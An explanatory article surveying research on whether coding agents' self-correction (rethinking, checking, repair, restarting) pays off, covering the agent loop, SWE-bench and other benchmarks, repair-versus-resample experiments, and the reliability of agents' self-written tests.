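# Whether coding agents' self-correction helps, and what it costs

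## What is a self-corrective step in a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands until it stops. Commercial examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. People use them to fix reported bugs, add features and set up the environment in which a program runs. A good part of an agent's activity goes into finding and undoing its own mistakes. A self-corrective step is one in which the agent rethinks a plan, checks code it has written, or repairs code that turned out to be wrong. These steps cost money because each one calls the model again, and providers bill by the token, the unit of text (a word or part of a word) that a model reads and writes.

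### The agent loop

The language model inside a coding agent can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or run a program itself. A second program, the harness (some papers say scaffold or framework), gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in OpenAI's Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on what the sandbox permits, the current working directory and, at the end, the user's request. The model returns either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run the command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times and ends when the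 model returns a message with no tool request.

A step is one model call, together with the action it triggers and the result that comes back. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026), a study of when agents stop working, counts steps this way. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) counts the thought, the action and the result separately, so 30 steps as defined here can come to about 90 in its figures. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt until the agent stops, and its step-by-step record is the trajectory. The context is all the input the model receives at a given step, including the record of earlier steps.

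The model's only memory of the run is its context, so all it can know about an earlier mistake is what the context holds, such as the faulty edit, the error message and its own reasoning at the time. A wrong idea therefore stays in the context, next to the evidence against it, until the harness compresses the context, which Codex does once it passes a set size. Every step also lengthens the context, which makes the next step more expensive. Nothing in the loop indicates that the task is done, so an agent stops when the model judges the work finished or when it reaches the harness's step limit, which Cim and colleagues set between 100 and 250 steps.

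### Rethinking, checking and repair

Rethinking takes place inside a single model call. Before answering or acting, a current model usually writes out its reasoning in what providers call reasoning tokens. As it does so, it may switch plans or notice that an edit it was about to make would break something elsewhere. Because the model receives no new evidence during this step, rethinking can catch a slip in logic but cannot uncover a fact about the program that neither the context nor the model's training supplies. Providers offer an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons.

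To check its work, the agent gathers evidence by running the project's existing tests, writing and running a small script, building the program, or rereading the code it has changed. The agent does some of this because the harness's instructions require it. According to *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), the open-source harness SWE-agent has instructions to write a script that reproduces the bug, run it again after the edit, and think about edge cases. But the instructions seem to matter less than one might expect. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 18 validation actions per run in SWE-agent, whose instructions are about 350 characters long, and 20 in OpenHands, a harness whose instructions are 5,602 characters long.

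There is no sharp line between checking and ordinary reading. Cim and colleagues count test runs, test scripts and builds as verification, but they count inspecting code and recent changes as exploration. Their verification figures therefore exclude cases where an agent carefully rereads its own edit.

Repair means changing code after a sign of error, which may be a failing test, a crash, a syntax error, or something the agent noticed on a second reading. Majgaonkar and colleagues divide an attempt into diagnosis, reproduction of the bug, a plan, the edit and verification. When verification fails, the agent goes through the same phases again. A repair can fail even when the sign of error is accurate and the agent responds to it. In one of their cases, Pylint, a program that checks Python code, was ignoring its users' lists of files to skip. SWE-agent reproduced the bug and reasoned correctly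 about its cause, but its first edit made Pylint skip every file. It then debugged and wrote new test cases, but never made the one structural change that would have let the faulty function read the user's settings.

Repair is harder to recognise in thousands of trajectories than to define. Mehtiyev and Assunção classify steps with fixed text rules that distinguish a clean edit from one that causes a syntax error, and a passing test run from a failing one or a crash. Their closest label for repair is a new edit to a file the agent has already edited. That label also covers an agent writing its fix in two parts, so counts of repairs taken from logs are approximate.

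Restarting from scratch differs from repairing an existing attempt. A new run begins with the original code and an empty record, so it loses the old patch (the set of code changes an agent has made or submits) and the reasoning behind it, including whatever was right in them. Repair seems to suit an attempt that is nearly correct, and a restart one that rests on a mistaken idea the agent would likely keep following if it kept its context. Correction can also come from outside the agent. The system in *Wink* (2026) follows a coding agent's trajectory, detects misbehaviour as it happens and offers guidance, which the agent still has to act on.

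### Two runs on one task

Mehtiyev and Assunção illustrate the difference with a bug in Django, a widely used Python web framework. The task, django-15863, needs a one-line fix to floatformat, a function that formats numbers for display and was losing precision on Python's Decimal numbers. They compare two runs that used the SWE-agent harness, one with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and the other with OpenAI's much older GPT-4.

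The agent with Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions. It browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit with no syntax errors, checked its work in several rounds and submitted a patch that solved the task. The agent with GPT-4 took 36 actions. It also found the right file, but it edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran Django's test suite, and failed.

The two runs differ in what their steps consisted of, not in length. The agent with GPT-4 made many repairs, mostly in response to feedback about syntax. A syntax error shows only that a file no longer parses as Python. To find out whether floatformat keeps its digits, the agent would have needed to run the code.

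In the successful run, the agent's one edit was already correct. The rounds of checking that followed didn't change the submitted patch, so the agent would have scored the same without them, though it couldn't have known this at the time. A check that passes is still useful because it would have caught a mistake if there had been one, but a single run can't show how often that would happen.

This pair of runs can't show that checking caused the success either. The two models are generations apart, each contributes one run, and 16 of the 19 agents in the study solved the task. Mehtiyev and Assunção use the pair to motivate their statistics, not to support a finding. They also describe a run in which an agent succeeded by repairing its own edits. On astropy-13579, a task from an astronomy library, an agent built on the model Kimi K2 explored the code first, then made a series of failing edits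 before reaching a passing test. The GPT-4 run was also 32 steps long, but the agent began editing at once and alternated between edits and crashes without recovering.

### The benchmarks and their hidden tests

Both tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. It has 500 tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts from a GitHub issue, meaning a bug report or request, that developers had already resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. When it stops, the grader applies the agent's patch and runs the benchmark's hidden tests, which the agent cannot see. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The rest pass on the original code and should still pass after the fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken other functions. The patch must pass all the tests.

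The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are mostly small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes them as simple bug fixes in familiar projects, and 161 of the 500 need a change of only one or two lines.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty grading. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate issues but the description mentions only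 one. The audited tasks were selected for difficulty, but the flawed ones, about 82, make up 16% of the benchmark even if every task outside the audit is sound. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the benchmark by the research institute Epoch AI, carries the label "Flawed" and cites an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% errors.

The other reason is contamination. The issues and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or details of the task text word for word on some tasks. On one Django task, the tests require a parameter, edit_only, that the description does not clearly ask for, but GPT-5.2's reasoning included roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

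Both faults probably make self-correction look less useful than it is on new tasks. If a test requires a name that the agent could not have guessed, checking won't reveal it, and the extra steps add cost without raising the score. If the model remembers the fix, its first edit is right and later steps look unnecessary. Comparing the same model on the same tasks, with and without some form of correction, gives a less biased measure than raw scores, but doesn't remove the bias entirely.

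SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, describes 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories, 731 of them public. The reference fixes average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and the benchmark excludes edits of ten lines or fewer. A fix must again pass two sets of hidden tests, one for the requested change and one for existing behaviour. To avoid the get_annotation problem, Scale AI added written requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of functions and classes, but this worked only in part. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for Verified, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because the tests miss so much that an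 incomplete fix passes. By then the best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of command-line work, including system administration, security, data science and model training. Each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated copy of a computer system where the agent works), a test suite and a reference solution. Version 2.0, the main benchmark in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), has 89 tasks. The tests check only the container's final state, so the score gives no credit for intermediate actions. Zhao, Li and colleagues chose the benchmark for *Failure as a Process* (2026) partly because this leaves the agent's route to the final state open to study.

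Code can also pass hidden tests without being good. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review patches that the automated grader had accepted. The maintainers would not have merged many of these pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes). An agent that spends ten steps tidying a correct patch gains nothing on the benchmark, even if a maintainer would prefer the tidier version.

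### Success and cost

Self-correction affects both an agent's chance of success and its cost, but a benchmark score measures only success. Cim and colleagues imagine two agents that make the same correct edit at step 10. One submits it immediately. The other spends 40 more steps rerunning tests, inspecting the code that calls the edited function and reviewing its changes, then submits the same patch. Both receive full credit, though the second took five times as many steps, each over a longer context than the last. Extra steps can also lower the chance of success if they lead the agent to abandon a correct patch. Occasionally they save money, when an early check catches a mistake before the agent builds on it.

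Cost and success rate can be combined into the cost per solved task, which is the average cost of a run divided by the probability that it succeeds. Extra checking lowers this figure only if it raises the success rate by a larger proportion than it raises the cost. Suppose a run costs $1 and checking adds 20 cents. An agent that succeeds on 50% of its tasks would then need to exceed 60% for the checking to pay for itself, while one that succeeds on 10% would need to exceed only 12%. For an agent that already succeeds on 90%, no improvement is enough, because the rate would have to exceed 108%. The same checking can therefore lower the cost per solved task on hard tasks and raise it on easy ones, even if it catches real mistakes in both.

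When a run fails, the measure includes only the cost of the run itself, as if the user learned of the failure at once and could pay for another attempt. That is nearly true on a benchmark, but at work a wrong patch that looks finished takes up a reviewer's time or ends up in the product. Mehtiyev and Assunção count developer review time and lost trust, as well as computing, among the losses from failure. A user who can't easily tell a good patch from a bad one may therefore sensibly pay for checks that aren't worthwhile by this measure.

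## Does repairing a failed program beat writing a new one?

When a program fails its tests, an agent can repair it or write a new one. The two are hard to compare in a full agent run, because the agent also reads files, runs commands and accumulates context before its first edit. Researchers therefore compare them on single programs. The model writes one function from a short description, and a script tests it. Many of the tasks come from HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python functions, or MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. APPS adds interview and competition problems. Most of these tasks are far simpler than those in SWE-bench, but the experimenter can control exactly what the model is given on its second try.

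### The 2023 experiments

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, up to four times. With GPT-4, the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On school maths problems the score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, because the models rarely spotted their errors. In 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that "everything looks good". Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, gave the model the results of running its program and had it explain the code in words before revising it. Accuracy rose by up to 12% where unit tests (short tests of a single function) were available, and by 2 to 3% on database queries without tests.

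Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers to reasoning questions with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Earlier papers had reported gains on the same kind of question, but their loops used the answer key to stop as soon as the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The answer key kept right answers from changing but gave no hint about how to fix wrong ones. In coding, tests can also keep correct programs from being changed, as far as the tests are complete.

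*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with writing fresh ones at the same budget. On APPS, GPT-4 with repair beat fresh sampling by up to 8%, while GPT-3.5 gained only slightly, and only at the largest budgets. The result also depended on how the budget was split. Ten first programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many tasks as 20 fresh programs, but two first programs with ten repairs each solved only 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh ones.

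*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* attributes the limited gains from self-repair to the quality of the feedback. Sixteen programmers explained what was wrong with 40 failing GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 then attempted repairs using either their explanations or its own. 52.6% of the repairs passed with the programmers' explanations, compared with 33.3% with GPT-4's. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers'.

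### The fresh-attempt baseline

A repair loop gives the model extra attempts, which help even if earlier failures do nothing to improve later attempts. Suppose each fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker recognises any correct program. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.4, three attempts give 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%. A repair loop that raises the model's success rate from 40% to 70% in three attempts would therefore do worse than having the model answer the original prompt three times.

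Under these assumptions, allowing more retries solves more tasks without changing the average cost per solved task. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the process stops at the first success, that average is c/p, however many attempts the user allows.

Real retries solve fewer tasks than the formula gives, because p varies from task to task. Take a model that succeeds 80% of the time on half its tasks and never on the other half. Its average is still 40%, but three attempts solve 99.2% of the easy half and none of the rest, or 49.6% overall. Of the tasks it fails once, five in six belong to the impossible half, so a second fresh attempt succeeds on only 13% of them. A repair therefore needs a success rate above 13%, rather than 40%, to be the better second step. The cost per solved task also rises with each retry, because a larger share of the money goes to tasks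 the model can't do.

A fair comparison must also give both methods the same information. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran existing repair tools for up to ten rounds with three low-cost models (Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini). They tested one code-writing tool with and without the test cases in the first prompt. The first repair raised the completion rate by 4.6% when the prompt included the tests and nearly tenfold when it didn't. In the second case, the model first saw the tests in failure messages, so most of the gain probably came from the tests, and a fresh attempt with the tests in its prompt should have achieved it too. Huang and colleagues had found the same flaw in one of the Self-Refine experiments. Putting the full instructions in the first prompt scored 81.8%, and self-correction afterwards lowered the score to 75.1%.

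### Small models and their own failed programs

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) includes the missing control. It tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home graphics card, on the 378 tasks in MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model wrote one program per task and, if it failed, had up to eight retries under one of four conditions. Blind resampling repeated only the original prompt. The placebo added the failed program and a statement that it was wrong, with no further detail. Test feedback added the failed program, the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. Reflection gave the same information as test feedback and also asked for a written diagnosis before the new code. Verma fixed the hypotheses in advance. The same tests triggered the retries and decided the score, so the checker always agreed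 with the score.

The table gives the share of tasks each model had solved after eight retries, with the output tokens used in brackets.

| Model size | Blind resampling | Placebo | Test feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% (63k) | 68.8% (90k) | 68.8% (129k) | 68.8% (345k) |
| 3 billion | 77.8% (76k) | 70.9% (89k) | 73.5% (84k) | 74.3% (284k) |
| 7 billion | 82.0% (49k) | 80.2% (59k) | 81.0% (55k) | 82.8% (122k) |

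The smallest model solved 56.6% of tasks on its first attempt, so test feedback seems to add 12 points, but blind resampling added 18. The placebo scored 6.1 points below blind resampling at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.9 points below at 3 billion, both statistically significant differences. At 7 billion, the gap was under 2 points and not significant. The content of the test output made no detectable difference. Feedback scored 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points above the placebo at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and none of these differences was significant. Even blind resampling fell far short of the formula, which predicts that a model with p = 0.566 would solve more than 99.9% of tasks after nine attempts.

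Verma's headline figure of 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens compares blind resampling with reflection. Compared with plain test feedback, blind resampling used half the output tokens at the smallest model size, but only about 10% fewer at the other two. At 7 billion parameters, reflection solved three more tasks than blind resampling and used 73,000 more output tokens. These counts exclude input tokens. Repair prompts also include the failed program, so the difference in total cost would be somewhat larger.

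Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring, meaning that a model shown its failed program tends to make small edits to it, whereas a fresh attempt can land on a different approach. Consistent with this, between 33% and 68% of retries with the failed program in the prompt were near-copies of it, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Prompt length alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding two solved programs from other tasks had no measurable effect. The penalty also appeared with DeepSeek-Coder, a model family from another laboratory, and was just as large when Verma ran the smallest Qwen model at full numerical precision.

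The evidence that anchoring causes the penalty is weaker than the evidence that the penalty exists. Reflection reduced the copying, but at 1.5 billion parameters it scored exactly the same as the placebo and feedback conditions, so weaker anchoring didn't improve results there. Across six model configurations, the penalty shrank steadily as the quality of the first attempt rose (a correlation of 0.96, though on only six points). Verma takes this to mean that anchoring does more harm when the first program is worse. If so, the penalty would disappear in models not much better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but repair would not necessarily beat writing a new program.

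### Larger models

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared repairing a program with writing new ones on HumanEval. Each model was tested both ways, first writing a program and making up to four repairs using the error message, and separately writing five independent programs. Llama 3.1 8B solved more problems with independent programs (79.9% against 76.8%), and Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way. Repair did better with Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%) and Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%). Across the four models, repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens.

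These wins are narrow; the gap for the 70-billion-parameter model is four problems out of 164. Arimbur also ran repair at temperature zero, where the model always picks its likeliest next token, but generated the fresh programs at 0.8, which adds randomness. This difference could bias the comparison either way, because temperature zero may give a stronger first program but also makes a repair loop more likely to repeat itself. The token saving is probably overstated, because the count for resampling appears to include all five programs even when the first one passed, while the repair loop stopped at its first success.

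Still, larger models seem to get more out of an error message. When Arimbur asked models to reason step by step about the cause of an error before fixing it, the gain from two repairs rose from 6.7 to 12.2 points for the 70-billion model and from 9.8 to 11.6 for the 8-billion one. The kind of error matters too. Models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that failed on an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave the wrong output, since a wrong output gives the model little information about where the logic is wrong.

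One remedy is to give the model more information, such as an execution trace, which records what the program did as it ran. In experiments in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026), a single trace largely stopped models from resubmitting the same code, but successful edits rose much less. The share of attempts after which more tests passed went from 13% to 17% on one benchmark and from 12% to 24% on another. Total tokens fell by 3.9% on BigCodeBench and 16.0% on HumanEval but rose by 16.7% on the harder LiveCodeBench.

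*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) tests the most capable models of any study of this kind. It covers GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval, MBPP+ and two levels of APPS, in Python and Java. For each task, the models wrote several initial programs, and those that failed went through up to ten rounds of repair. Depending on the condition, the model received either just a critique of its current program or the whole history of its earlier attempts.

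Recovery depended mostly on the task. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one other first program for the same task had passed than if all the others had failed. A fresh attempt also has a good chance on tasks where another first program passed. Repair may still cost less or succeed more often on those tasks, but the 36-fold figure doesn't show whether it does, because it compares tasks with each other, not repair with resampling. Still, the figure gives little reason to expect repair to solve tasks the model otherwise fails, and Olausson and colleagues noticed in 2023 that success at repair and success at writing from scratch rise and fall together.

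These models still copied their failed programs. When they never repaired a program, they gave the same wrong program in all ten attempts about 38% of the time with only the critique, and about 49% of the time with the full history. The history did not improve the recovery rate, and it lowered the rate by 7.5 points on competition problems. This is consistent with anchoring, and it is a concern for agents because their context keeps every failed edit by default.

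### How many rounds

Gains come early in all of these experiments. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, 53% of the total improvement came at the first repair. Two rounds produced 76% to 95% of the gains in Arimbur's experiments, and Kiecker and colleagues found little further gain after three or four. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 also stalled after about two passes of unaided repair, returning to the same lines and making similar changes. But in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over successive rounds, while models without a reasoning phase levelled off early.

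Adnan and Kuhn report in *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models* that models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts, and that a well-timed fresh start restores it. Part of this decay must be a sorting effect, because the easy tasks are solved first and later rounds contain harder ones. Verma's curves flattened under blind resampling too. But anchoring on the failed program can explain why a fresh start would help once repair has stalled, which sorting can't. One or two repairs followed by a new program looks like a sensible default for short programs, though no one has yet tested it against repair alone and rewriting alone on current frontier models.

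The comparison between repairing and rewriting carries over less easily to agents. Rewriting a function takes a few hundred tokens, but an agent that restarts on a real code repository first has to find the relevant files again. Agents may also face this choice less often. In the repository tasks of *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), 54% to 66% of attempts by commercial agents consisted of one edit with no later change, whether or not the agents could run code. When they could run code, Claude Code changed its code after a test run in 67.5% of cases and Codex in 31.0%.

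### When a revision breaks a correct program

Blind resampling with a perfect checker never loses a correct program, but repair can if the loop continues after finding one. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) started from wrong programs for 30 HumanEval tasks and forced the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to revise each one three times. They varied the evidence given with each revision in six ways and ran each combination of task and evidence five times, for 900 runs. With an up-to-date report on the failing tests, 82.0% of programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. By the third revision, 85.3% had been correct at some point, so 16% of these runs ended with a wrong program after finding a correct one.

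Runs with no test evidence scored 68.7%, 68.7% and 70.7%. The test report added about 13 points after one revision, but a forced second revision erased that gain. The obvious defence is to stop when the tests pass. Gao and colleagues replayed the runs under different stopping rules. When the model's own declaration decided, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong, compared with 2.4% when the program also had to pass the tests the model could see. The second rule relies on tests someone else wrote, and agents often have only their own.

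Gao and colleagues then tested the effect of an outdated failure report. For 27 of the tasks, they saved one wrong and one correct program, then gave the model the correct program with the wrong one's failure report. The prompt allowed the model to return the code unchanged. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 broke the correct program in 34 of 135 trials, compared with 4 of 135 when the report was current. The 7-billion-parameter version failed in 12 trials with the outdated report and 5 with a current one, a difference too small to be conclusive. In all five failures with a current report, the model said the work was done and returned no code.

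In one task, the function encrypts text by shifting each letter four places, and the original bug was a shift of twelve. The old report listed real inputs and expected outputs but described the buggy version, and in all five trials the smaller model changed the correct 4 back to 12. The larger model did not make this mistake, though it broke correct programs on more tasks overall. Staleness does not explain all of that harm. Neutral text of the same length led the larger model to break 17 of 135 correct programs, and the difference from the stale report was not statistically conclusive. Irrelevant text in the context seems to prompt edits by itself.

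Whether another revision is worthwhile depends on how likely the program is to be correct already. Let q be that probability, α the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program, and β the chance that it damages a correct one. A revision changes the probability of being correct by (1 − q)α − qβ, so it hurts on average once q exceeds α/(α + β). For the 14-billion model with current reports, α was 89% and β 3%, so revising helps on average until the program is about 97% likely to be correct. If stale reports repaired wrong programs just as well, which Gao and colleagues didn't measure, the damage they cause to correct programs would lower that threshold to 78%.

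Without evidence from tests, the threshold, meaning the share of already-correct programs above which another round of revision does net harm, can be very low. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) had two small models repeatedly look for bugs in the same competition program, without tests or a record of earlier changes. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one small edit at a time, it repaired wrong programs in 2.3% of rounds and damaged correct ones in 29.3%, which puts the threshold near 7%. Rewriting the whole file did less harm, and the threshold was about 38%. Many runs never settled, because the model kept adding and removing the same change.

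Newer models do far better at a single review. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) gave six late-2026 models, among them GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, short correct and buggy programs and asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. The models missed 0.8% of the buggy programs, and when they caught one, the fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. They wrongly rejected 5.9% of the correct programs, and only some of the edits they then proposed did damage. Even if all of those edits had done damage, a review would fix more programs than it broke unless more than about 94% were already correct, so one review is worth having for most code of this kind. But the bugs came from benchmarks, whereas a model checking its own work has to find a mistake it has just made.

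## How reliable are the tests that agents correct themselves with?

Most of the repair experiments above gave the model tests that someone else had written, often the same ones that decided the score. An agent working on a code repository cannot see the hidden tests that decide its score. It can run the project's existing tests, but those were written for the software's behaviour before the change, so they can show that a patch has broken something but rarely that it does what the issue asks. To check the new behaviour, the agent usually has to work out the correct result and write its own test. If it has misread the issue, its test is likely to contain the same mistake.

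### False passes and false alarms

A test can mislead an agent in two ways. In a false pass, wrong code passes and the agent submits it. In a false alarm, correct code fails because the test checks for the wrong result, and the agent may then change the code unnecessarily.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, describe how a false pass arises. Suppose a bug occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition repairs the ordinary case, writes a test with an ordinary list and sees it pass. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because it can overlook the same condition in all of them. A false pass can also occur when the tests don't check something the agent got right. In an experiment in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an agent wrote a document service that correctly tied each user's place in a list of results to that user,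 but none of its tests checked this. When the experimenters planted a fault that tied the place to the login session instead, the program still passed all the agent's tests, but an independent verifier caught the fault.

How far an agent should trust a failing test depends on how likely its code was to be correct before the test ran. Let q be the probability that the code is correct, f the chance that the test fails correct code, and d the chance that it fails wrong code. The share of failures that are false alarms is then qf / (qf + (1 − q)d). Suppose a test catches 80% of wrong programs and fails 10% of correct ones. If 90% of the programs are correct, 53% of the test's failures are false alarms. That share drops to 5% if only 30% of the programs are correct.

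### Self-written tests on short programs

Chen, Tao and colleagues measured both errors in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, published at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on HumanEval, MBPP and the competition problems in LiveCodeBench. For each problem, the model wrote a program and ten tests, each consisting of an input and the output the model expected. If the program failed any test, the model revised it, for up to two rounds. The researchers then scored the result with the benchmark's own tests.

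The models were better at choosing valid inputs than at predicting outputs. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were right. But a single wrong expected output can fail a correct program, and only 59.1% of GPT-4o's test sets had no wrong outputs.

The table shows the results when GPT-4o first ran its tests on the programs it wrote for LiveCodeBench. The percentages are calculated from the study's counts of correct and wrong programs that passed or failed.

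| Difficulty | Programs that were correct | Correct programs that failed the self-tests | Wrong programs that failed the self-tests | Failures that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89% | 63% | 82% | 87% |
| Medium | 33% | 85% | 97% | 30% |
| Hard | 6% | 100% | 97% | 6% |

As the problems got harder, GPT-4o's tests rejected more of the correct programs, but a failure became better evidence of a bug because most of the programs were wrong. Repair also helped more on harder problems. When GPT-4o was told only that its program was wrong, its accuracy on medium problems rose from 33.1% to 41.1% after one round. On easy problems it gained 0.6 points, while the other three models lost between 3.2 and 6.3. On HumanEval, all four models did worse after repair.

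More detailed feedback usually made things worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's HumanEval score fell from 89.0% to 79.3% in two rounds when it saw the failing input, expected output and actual output along with the verdict, compared with 86.6% when it saw only the verdict. A wrong expected output gives the model a wrong target. Showing only an execution trace, without the verdict or expected output, avoided most of the decline but brought little improvement. GPT-4o's average over the three benchmarks rose from 70.1% to 71.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and Llama's fell slightly.

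The study did not compare repair with fresh attempts, and the models it tested are now old. It also left open whether the results would hold for work on whole repositories, which later studies of full agents examine.

### What agents' own tests contain

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, all in the simple harness mini-SWE-agent. The harness's instructions recommend testing edge cases but leave the rest to the model. Writing tests was not associated with solving tasks. GPT-5.2 created a test file in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one in 97.6% of its runs and solved 63.4%. GPT-5.2 may still have checked its work with short commands or the project's existing tests, because the study counted only new files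 with test-like names.

Many of these files are not tests in the strict sense. An assertion fails if its condition is false, whereas a print statement only displays a value. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files, they contained on average about 20 such print statements and five assertions per task. Printing a value avoids the problem of a wrong expected output, but the model that wrote the code still has to judge whether the value is right.

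The study also changed the prompt. When told to write at least one new test file, GPT-5.2 solved 359 of 500 tasks, as many as before, but it gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others. It also used 19.8% more output tokens. When told to write no new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and used 49% fewer input tokens, or 47% fewer per solved task. The loss was not statistically significant, but each model ran once per prompt, and the data are also compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points.

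### Passing self-tests and hidden tests

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues compared agents' self-tests with hidden tests on larger jobs. Their benchmark, released in October 2026, has 73 tasks from 53 open-source repositories, each modeled on the way developers extend one feature over time. The tasks are divided into 263 stages, and the developers' own change for a typical stage adds or alters 426 lines of source code. An agent receives a written specification for one stage at a time and continues in the same session, building on its own earlier code. Hidden tests check each stage, but the agent isn't told the results, and code from a failed stage stays in place. The researchers tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

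The agents ended 73.8% of the 2,630 stages they attempted with a passing self-test. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing self-test and 50.4% of all stages. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, the pass rates on these hidden tests were 68.6% after a passing self-test and 68.1% after a failing one. Harder stages might produce more failing self-tests and so distort the comparison, but the gap between passing and failing self-tests was still five points when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task.

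The agents' tests were least reliable after a failed stage. In 713 cases, an agent followed a failed stage with one that ended on a passing self-test, and only 24.5% of these later stages passed the hidden tests. When the previous stage had succeeded, 71.3% of stages ending on a passing self-test did. Among all stages, with or without a passing self-test, 22.6% passed after a failure and 70.2% after a success, so a passing self-test meant a pass rate only one or two points higher. Whether the previous stage had worked, which the agent did not know, mattered far more.

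An agent could in principle have found the earlier mistake, since it had access to the old specification and its own code. According to three language models that labelled the trajectories, the agent never noticed the earlier failure in 94.9% of the stages that followed one. A human annotator agreed with these labels in 56 of 60 sampled stages. Agents repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where they noticed it, so detection seems to be a bigger obstacle than repair.

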